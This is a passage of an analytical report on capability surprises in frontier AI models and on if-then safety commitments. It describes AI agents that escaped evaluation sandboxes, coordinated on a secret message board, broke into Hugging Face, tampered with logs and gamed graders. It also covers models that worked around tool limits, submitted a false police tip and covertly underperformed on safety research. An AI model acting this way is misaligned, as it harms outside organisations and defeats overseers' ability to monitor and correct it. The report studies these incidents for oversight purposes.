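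Unlike the earlier model, o3 could crop and enlarge parts of a picture while it reasoned. In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025), a programmer, gave it a photograph of an ordinary house with hills behind it in the small town of El Granada, California. After nearly seven minutes and about 25 crops, its first guess was a town about 200 miles away, and its second was correct. Willison then realised that ChatGPT had given the model his approximate location, which spoils this result as evidence. He removed the hidden location data from photographs of rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires, tried again, and still found the answers convincing.

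Willison also describes a match between o3 and Sam Patterson, a strong player of GeoGuessr, a game of working out locations from images. Patterson made the better guess in three of the five rounds, but o3 finished with a slightly higher total score because it won its rounds by larger margins.

These trials are informal, and naming the right town on a second attempt isn't obviously more precise than the city-level accuracy that OpenAI reported in 2023. They do suggest that people who need to hide their location can no longer safely share even photographs that show no landmarks. The ability also predated the publicity about it. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos*, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, notes that GPT-4o often gave the same correct answer as o3. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for eleven months, so the public may have been slow to notice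 the ability.

OpenAI responded in a statement to TechCrunch, which PetaPixel quotes. The company mentioned useful applications, such as identifying locations in an emergency, and described existing safeguards, including training models to refuse requests for private information and monitoring for abuse. o3's skill at identifying locations was a capability surprise if OpenAI skipped a location test because of the 2023 result, but not if the company knew how good the model was and accepted the risk.

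Later models did not improve consistently. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, published tests by the investigative group Bellingcat in which two versions of GPT-5 mistook a beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands for one in France. Google's AI Mode was the only model to locate it correctly. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a newer model is better at a particular task, or that the old limits still hold.

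### Who finds surprises, and how late

| Case | What the developer expected | Time before public discovery | Who found it | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 writes code (2020) | A general text model, with outsiders exploring its uses | About a week of private beta | Beta users, and OpenAI's own researchers | Built Codex |
| Step-by-step prompting (2022) | No known forecast; standard prompts gave low scores | Nearly two years after the first GPT-3 beta | Researchers in Tokyo and at Google | Later trained models to reason before answering |
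| Bing's long conversations (2023) | Mostly short exchanges about search | About a week | Preview users and journalists | Limited the length of conversations |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy (2025) | A subtle improvement in personality | About three days | Users, after some testers had sensed a problem | Restored the previous version and changed its launch review |
| Photo location with o3 (2025) | City-level accuracy, if the 2023 result still held | Two days, or up to eleven months counting from GPT-4o | Users | Pointed to existing safeguards |

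People outside the company played a part in all five cases, partly because there are so many of them. CFG quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as arguing that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people to discover some of what it can do. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days of its release. Two researchers later discovered that it behaved absurdly when asked to repeat certain strings. When asked to repeat "TheNitromeFan", for instance, it answered "128".

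Users are much more likely than testers to encounter rare behaviour because they hold many more conversations. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, testers who hold 1,000 typical conversations have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. A million users with one conversation each will see it about 100 times. Good testers improve their odds by looking where they expect trouble, but that helps less with problems nobody anticipates.

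However, more testing would not have solved every problem in the table. The change in GPT-4o appeared often enough that a handful of staff noticed it, but the company launched the update anyway. Someone had to think of step-by-step prompting, and thousands of people could have used GPT-3 every day without thinking of it.

The short delays are less reassuring than they look, because flattery and strange conversations are obvious to anyone using the model and people enjoy posting them. An ability that only an expert would recognise could go unnoticed for much longer. The prompting result is probably the better guide to such abilities.

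### The problem of selection

One objection is that these cases are a biased sample. News stories rarely cover models that did what their developers predicted, and developers get a lot right. Ganguli and colleagues point out that overall error falls predictably enough as models grow to make investment in larger ones less risky. Companies also make specific forecasts about dangerous abilities. When OpenAI released o3, it judged the model to be below its "High" threshold for biological risk, but expected its models to cross that threshold soon and was already putting more work into safeguards.

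The objection is correct that five failures cannot show how often developers are wrong, because nobody has counted the forecasts that came true. The cases also end in April 2025, too early to show whether OpenAI's new launch process works. They can still show that models have reached the public with important abilities or faults that their developers' tests had missed, since a single well-documented case is enough for that.

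Selection also hides failures, because a surprise enters the record only if somebody notices it and tells other people. Shameem and Willison were happy to share what they found, but someone who finds that a model can help with a crime has good reason to keep quiet.

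## Surprises inside the company before release

Developers try to find dangerous abilities before outsiders can. In 2026, several of the most important surprises came up in tests before anyone had decided whether to release the model. Anthropic made one of these discoveries without harming outsiders, but in a case at OpenAI the test itself caused damage.

### How Anthropic found Claude Mythos Preview's abilities

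In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws in software than at exploiting them. This was reassuring, because an attacker who finds a flaw still has to write an exploit, a working program that takes advantage of it. Within a month the company had a model that could both find flaws and exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests.

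In the first test, the researchers asked each model to turn patched flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. The second test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
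|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Crashes at the two mildest levels | About 250–275 | 595 |
| Crashes at levels 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Complete control (level 5) | 0 | 10 |

A team that counted only mild crashes would have seen the number roughly double, the sort of gain people expect from a new model, and would have missed that complete takeovers went from zero to ten. One likely reason is that small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to carry an attack all the way through worried Anthropic most in its internal testing.

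Carlini and colleagues also state that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, there was never a proposal to build a hacking model that a reviewer could have objected to. It also means that other companies should expect the same thing, since Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that every other leading lab is pursuing the same general improvements.

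Announcements like this one deserve some suspicion, since a company can benefit from describing its product as frighteningly powerful. Outsiders also couldn't check most of the flaws at the time, because over 99% were still unpatched and Anthropic was withholding the details. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. It also notes that models were already improving rapidly in this field.

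Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview and gave it to selected organisations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic explains in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that before a general release it had to make progress on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. The surprise therefore seems to have been one of timing. Anthropic knew that models were getting better at hacking, but the ability arrived before the safeguards that a general release would have needed. No release decision had yet gone wrong, because the company tested first and was willing to change its plans.

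Its testers had also worked in containers they isolated from the internet and other systems. The quality of that isolation matters a great deal with a model like this one.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The tests were supposed to take place in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where a model can run programs without affecting anything outside. But the models got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to pass the tests. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible.

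*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives most of the chronology. The account of the 27 June alert comes from OpenAI's longer technical report, which Sabin summarises in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
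| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using this improvised message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, responders trace it to agents using the message board, and on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, but agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
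| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and expand their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses a breach |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test runs |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, notifies Hugging Face and goes public |

The decision of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. The on-call staff already knew that agents were using a message board nobody had given them to move through the network. But the staff were looking at a hacking test, in which odd behaviour is normal, and nothing outside the company had yet been harmed, so the decision was probably less reckless than it looks in hindsight. They probably needed a strong reason to stop an important evaluation, and a strange message board may not have seemed like one.

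The next failure was in communication. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the problem as a security fault in one service, closed a route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and let the evaluations resume. The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect. Staff in different parts of the company had seen enough to justify a pause, but nobody with the authority to order one had combined their observations.

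The damage was serious but could have been much worse. Sabin reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into a user's account at another service. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company, and other state attorneys general have asked it to preserve documents.

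Hugging Face announced the breach three days before OpenAI's decisive alert and five days before OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. For most of those five days, OpenAI didn't know that its agents had carried out the attack.

### Why nobody stopped it sooner

OpenAI already had automated monitors suited to this problem, which read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of trouble. Before July the company used them on many of its large training runs and on most use of coding agents by its staff, but not on these evaluations. The evaluations also lacked the system prompts, reviewing models and misuse classifiers that customers' versions of the models have.

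OpenAI later tested what these protections might have done. The standing instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test more than a hundredfold. It also found that its chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

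That second result is weaker than it looks because it describes the monitoring system OpenAI was running in August, after staff had used lessons from the incident to make their monitors better at spotting this type of behaviour. A monitor built without that knowledge might have done worse. A page to the security team also protects people only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert and the responders traced it to the right cause, but the evaluation continued.

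OpenAI also looked for the origins of the behaviour. The test, called ExploitGym, contained 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The models rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. During an earlier training run that contributed to the main model, agents had increasingly cheated by probing their surroundings, and the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. There was evidence of the problem before the July tests began, but OpenAI found much of it only when it went back to look.

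The agents gained nothing from this. Most already had the answer the test required but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, and the third was from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and was working under contract to METR. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

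Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked together for days on ways to make the scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. The attempted tampering matters for any company that relies on logs to find out what its models have done.

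Individual agents behaved quite differently. According to OpenAI, some read the message board, judged that the others were doing something unethical, and refused to join in. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it after a fellow agent posted an approval it had no authority to give. A test of one agent working alone could easily have produced a reassuring result without showing what a thousand of them would do together.

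OpenAI could redact the investigators' report, although Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they mark. Redwood Research adds that the investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's own report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims. The account of who knew what in May and June, which matters most for judging OpenAI's management, therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

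### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the main model's weights and paused some of its training. It also made several lasting changes:

- It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in its newer Astra class, the rule covers every use that involves tools.
- It has built stronger barriers between risky work and the internet, so that one compromised service should not be enough to let a model out.
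- It is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.
- It is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.
- When the most severe alerts arrive, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

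The 30-minute rule is probably the most useful of these for surprises very unlike this one. On 27 June the staff could let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty about a severe alert is a reason to stop. But the rule applies only if the monitors grade the alert as severe, and in June they might well have given a lower grade to an alert about agents leaving notes for one another.

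The better isolation is valuable too, but it is easier to get wrong. OpenAI had tested and approved the old sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. Relying on a stronger sandbox again requires judging what the next model can't do.

### Was the break-in foreseeable?

Epoch AI has argued that benchmarks and expert opinion made it foreseeable that OpenAI's models could do this. A good deal of evidence supports this view. Anthropic had described Mythos Preview's exploits three months earlier. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyberattack abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

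Over the eight months from November to July, the first estimate implies a doubling and the second a little more than a tripling. Someone relying on the old trend would have underestimated the models by summer, but would still have expected them to be strong hackers. OpenAI was running a very hard hacking test, which suggests it expected its model to have some hacking ability.

An expert could predict that a model would be able to break into a company's servers without predicting that it would do so uninvited, while being tested. One of the METR investigators, whose work involves thinking about such events, titled her Planned Obsolescence piece *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

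What remains is mostly a behaviour surprise, since the models used a known type of ability against a target nobody had chosen. It is also a combination surprise, because agents that were meant to work separately pooled their discoveries. Both count as capability surprises under the definition used here. OpenAI left its reasoning monitors off these tests, let the evaluation continue after 27 June, and restarted testing in July. Each decision made sense only if the models were unlikely to do serious harm from inside the sandbox.

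How foreseeable the incident was affects how much sympathy OpenAI deserves. It also gives everyone else more reason to worry, because a correct forecast of the models' skill didn't protect Hugging Face. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts saw the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. If they were right, the model needed safeguards during development, before the evaluation that showed they were necessary.

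### Anthropic's unintended actions

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. It searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber tests and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. In all four cases the testers told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

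Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for this outside review led the company to an incident that its own search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further incidents as serious. This is fairly strong evidence that those transcripts contain no others, although the search would have missed any that its designers did not know how to describe.

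AISI had a similar experience with a later model, Claude Mythos 5, except that it had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 test runs the model acted beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

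In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that most of the behaviour came from persistence, with Claude working around obstacles to completing a task when it should have stopped.

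The best-known example, which involved no hacking, occurred on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the submission as spam and never forwarded it to police.

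Philadelphia police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than two and a half months after the model submitted it. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that the delay angered them. The spam filter prevented any harm, but the delay would have mattered if an investigator had spent those weeks following a false lead. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since the previous autumn, so a model need not be frontier or unreleased to cause this sort of surprise. The mistake was letting a model practise on websites where a form might reach a real person.

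Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic responded by changing its training and cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting off access is a blunt measure that gives up some realism, because a copy of a website won't reveal everything a model would do on the real one. But it also works against unwanted actions that nobody has thought of, as long as the model is actually disconnected, which it wasn't in the four earlier incidents.

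It is hard to say how common such events are. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log them systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Companies that search harder will find more incidents, so a long list may partly reflect a more honest effort. Some failures leave no outside victim to complain. For example, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on some safety research.

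### Is internal use a form of deployment?

Developers and regulators have traditionally paid most attention to the moment when customers get a model. These incidents strengthen the argument that internal use is a form of deployment too. It can be laid out in four steps:

1. A release needs careful control because it allows a model to affect people who had no part in the decision. Whether those people are customers is irrelevant.
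2. A model in internal use can also affect such people, because it may have access to the company's code, passwords and computers, and through them to the outside world.
3. Internal use begins when the developer knows less about the model than it will at release, and some of it takes place without the safeguards that customers' versions have.
4. A developer should therefore control the start of internal use in the way it controls a release, with a review beforehand, safeguards during use and somebody who has the authority to stop it.

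The first step is the most open to dispute. Release is also dangerous because it gives the model to strangers, some of them malicious, and because it may be hard to undo. Internal use usually avoids both problems, since the company chooses the users and can switch the model off, so not every release rule should apply inside the company. For example, a filter that blocks customers' requests for help with a bioweapon does little about a model that misbehaves during harmless requests. The argument depends only on the narrower claim that some of the harm comes from the model's own actions, whoever is using it.

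Until recently, the second step described a mostly hypothetical danger. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic discusses a model that uses its powerful access inside an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems. The OpenAI agents tampered with their developer's systems and then with someone else's. The third step also fits the July evaluations, in which OpenAI ran a new research model with fewer protections than it gives products it has studied for months.

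The main objection is that heavy restrictions on internal use would prevent the tests that reveal danger. OpenAI left safeguards off to find out what its models could do, and Anthropic describes this as standard practice in cybersecurity evaluations. This makes sense because if a model refuses to write an exploit, the tester learns only that the refusal worked on that occasion, not what would happen if someone stole the weights or found a jailbreak. If Anthropic had made Mythos Preview refuse such requests during testing, it might have recorded a score close to zero and released a model much more dangerous than it realized.

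This objection is strong against limiting what a model may attempt in a test, but much weaker against limiting what those attempts can reach. Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws while Anthropic kept it off the internet. Reading a model's reasoning as it works needn't lower its score either, and in July it might have given OpenAI a day's warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has since built for this purpose. When a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

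Safety controls can still interfere with testing. A classifier that ends a task for aggressive probing will sometimes end a legitimate hacking test, and the testers then lose part of the result. Some abilities are also hard to measure without access to the real internet, which is presumably why AISI used to provide it. OpenAI says its new controls required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. A developer that accepts these limits and delays will learn about some abilities later than a less careful competitor.

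But the objection applies only to tests of what a model can do. Most internal use is ordinary work, such as writing code or running experiments, which doesn't require switching off the safeguards. This work does require real access, however. An agent that maintains the company's software has to be able to change it, so the developer can't put the agent in a sealed sandbox and has to rely more on monitoring, narrow permissions and people who are willing to interrupt the work.

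## Commitments that depend on a forecast

Most safety frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to have stronger safeguards in place if its models reach a specified level of a dangerous ability. People can agree to this without agreeing on how dangerous AI will become. Two managers can sign the same promise even if one expects models to help build biological weapons next year and the other thinks they never will, because the stronger safeguards are required only if the ability appears.

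Suppose a developer worries that a future model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen. A full commitment has five parts:

1. The developer names the ability and sets a capability threshold for it.
2. It chooses tests that should show how close a model is to that level.
3. It repeats the tests at set intervals, for example whenever training compute has grown fourfold.
4. It adds a safety margin by setting the alarm well below the dangerous level, since models will improve before the next test.
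5. When a model sets off the alarm, the developer finishes the safeguards before any model reaches the threshold itself. If they aren't ready, it waits.

The developer uses a low test score both to clear today's model and to predict that nothing dangerous will appear before the next test. Relying on that prediction makes the developer's promise a forecast-based commitment, one that protects people only if the developer has correctly predicted which abilities will appear and roughly when.

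### How three companies write it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do at each threshold, whatever its competitors do, from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to take alone. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the main addition to that framework in 2026 was a set of Tracked Capability Levels, which call for assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level.

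OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three current texts. The company published a separate document on its legal obligations in May 2026, but OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company had begun to revise the framework.

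| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current text | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 2, April 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main dangers | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Misuse, including weapons and cyberattack; AI research; misalignment |
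| Levels | One threshold for each danger | High, then Critical | Tracked, then Critical |
| What a crossing calls for | The company's own plan, with stricter recommendations for the industry | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical | Proportionate measures at the tracked level, stricter governance at the critical one |

Google DeepMind's tracked levels give a second, earlier warning. Google DeepMind (2025) also states that, as part of normal development, it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. These safeguards help if the model is closer to that level than the company thought.

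An outsider can't tell from any of the three texts exactly how good a safeguard has to be. The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that risk is low and admits that developers may disagree about what counts as one.

### What has to be true

An if-then commitment protects people only if five assumptions hold:

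- The developer can name the danger in advance.
- Its tests can detect the ability.
- Models don't improve by more than the safety margin between tests.
- The safeguards are ready, and working, when a model reaches the threshold.
- The developer reads ambiguous results cautiously.

By late 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence about each.

### Naming the danger

Biological weapons are the best case for assuming that developers can forecast the dangers of their models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy covered these weapons in September 2023, when models were little more than chat programs, and the company later built safeguards against roughly the danger it had described.

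Hacking is a worse case. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed its references to cyber operations. Earlier versions had listed them as under assessment but set no formal threshold. Anthropic didn't explain the change, and Williams and Freund suggest the company may have thought cyberattacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That spring, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at hacking. Version 3.4 of the policy, written after that decision, still has no cyber threshold.

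People at Anthropic therefore judged that they should be cautious with Mythos Preview, though no threshold required it. The policy lets the company be more careful than its rules require, but outsiders can't count on that extra care because the company hasn't promised it.

OpenAI had named the danger of hacking, but its framework has a different limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that an ability counts as a risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the danger must be measurable. This is reasonable for a system that depends on tests, but it means that a danger nobody yet knows how to measure gets no threshold, however serious it may be.

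Behaviour is even harder to specify in advance than ability. OpenAI's framework could include a description of a model skilled enough to break into a company, but staff could not have predicted from that description that agents would attack Hugging Face to pass a test. Anthropic's misalignment threshold handles this better because it depends partly on how much people rely on a model and what the model can access. A developer can check which passwords an agent has without predicting how the agent might use them.

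### Detecting the ability

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is most useful when the model fails. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are harmless. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model could help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to get a clearer answer, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so the most realistic evidence is usually about an older model.

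Tests of automated research have the same problem. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model exceeded top human performance on every automated research task in the suite. In one task it made code run 399 times faster, compared with 190 times for Claude Opus 4.6. When a model passes every test, its results don't show how far it is beyond the level tested. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers, especially the senior ones, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

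Outside reviewers have been sceptical of such conclusions. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support that claim.

Some thresholds are more precise than any measurement of them. A model meets Anthropic's automated research threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI to progress twice as fast as it would without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. This means two years of normal progress in one year, which is a stronger condition than doubling each researcher's output.

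In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR had access to the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

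A wider study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the study's central estimate as roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the public version of the study and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

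### Growth between tests

Readers can infer the growth assumptions behind the first version of Anthropic's policy from its numbers. The company was to repeat its tests whenever effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. The policy also called for a sixfold safety margin, so that tests would flag a model at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

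Suppose a model only just passes as safe, at slightly below D/6, where D is the dangerous level. Before the next test, the developer increases effective compute by a factor of g, and somebody finds a way to improve the model after training that is worth a factor of e. The model then reaches about g × e × D/6, so the sixfold margin is enough to keep it below D only if g × e is less than 6.

| Change before the next test | Where the model ends up |
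|---|---|
| Fourfold growth in training, no new enhancement | 67% of the dangerous level |
| Fivefold enhancement, no further training | 83% |
| Fourfold growth and a fivefold enhancement | 333% |
| Tenfold enhancement, no further training | 167% |

Enhancements of these sizes are realistic, judging by the estimates of Davidson and colleagues and of Epoch AI. A fivefold enhancement alone exceeds the fourfold improvement that the developer planned to allow between tests. Because it involves no extra training, it doesn't trigger a new test under the compute rule, and the next required test is the three-month one. The sixfold margin would just cover this enhancement, but covering it together with the permitted fourfold growth in training would require a twentyfold margin.

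This example is deliberately unfavourable. Most models won't fall just below the alarm threshold, the gains differ between tasks, and good testers will already have tried the enhancements they know about. But a safety margin is meant to cover unfavourable cases, and this one could fail even if everyone followed the rules.

Anthropic also didn't fully follow the rules. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. Its tests in one field also weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. That is probably true of the late tests, but the missing elicitation is more worrying because, on Davidson and colleagues' estimate, step-by-step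 prompting alone could use up the whole margin before any growth.

Anthropic's second version, in October 2024, dropped the sixfold figure because the company didn't think the science of testing could support a precise one. It also lengthened the interval between tests for improvements made after training from three months to six. The company said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. That reason is sensible, but the longer interval gives a model more time to improve unobserved.

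A fixed number of months also allows more growth when progress speeds up. Anthropic's current policy illustrates a doubled rate of progress by comparing a normal year, in which effective compute grows ninefold, with an accelerated year, in which it grows 81-fold. At a steady pace, six months would bring threefold growth in the normal year and ninefold growth in the accelerated one. The old sixfold margin would cover threefold growth but not ninefold, even without any new enhancements.

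Scores can move a long way from one model to the next. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised its hardest simulated company network, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra starting access, all of which matters for judging the danger to real companies. More important for a developer relying on a margin, a tester who recorded only whether the whole attack worked would have scored the older model at zero, with no sign of how close it had come to succeeding.

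When Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of the benchmark, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch AI revised the problems in between, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but no plausible revision accounts for a gap that large. Mathematical ability isn't dangerous in itself, but if a dangerous ability improved this fast, a lab testing every six months would run only two or three tests while its models went from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding.

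A developer that follows a smooth overall trend will usually do better than these two striking cases suggest. However, even the overall pace is hard to judge while it is changing. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that it might notice a significant acceleration in its own development only after it had happened. Zinner found that a revised filing a week later added that this had already occurred. The company recognised the change late even though it has better data about its own progress than anyone else.

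### Having safeguards ready

The evidence here is better than for growth. Anthropic's early policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was meant for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The company developed classifiers to block such help and activated the standard in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost. It believes it did this work sooner because of the policy. An if-then commitment can therefore get a safeguard built when the company already has a fair idea of how to build it.

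A safeguard also has to be switched on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for eleven months on conversations with contractors. This affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, notes that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and had to revise its past risk rating. Contractors are presumably a smaller and better-known group than the public, which limits the likely harm. Even so, a check for whether the required classifier existed would have passed while the filters were off.

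At higher levels, some safeguards don't exist yet. In a report cited by Anthropic, RAND, an American research organisation, describes protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A single company could not meet that standard by next year, even with warning from a test.

Safeguards that do exist can also take a lot of computing power. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A developer with spare computing power can install such a system quickly, but the continuing overhead gives the developer a reason to hope that the threshold is still some way off.

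### Reading ambiguous results

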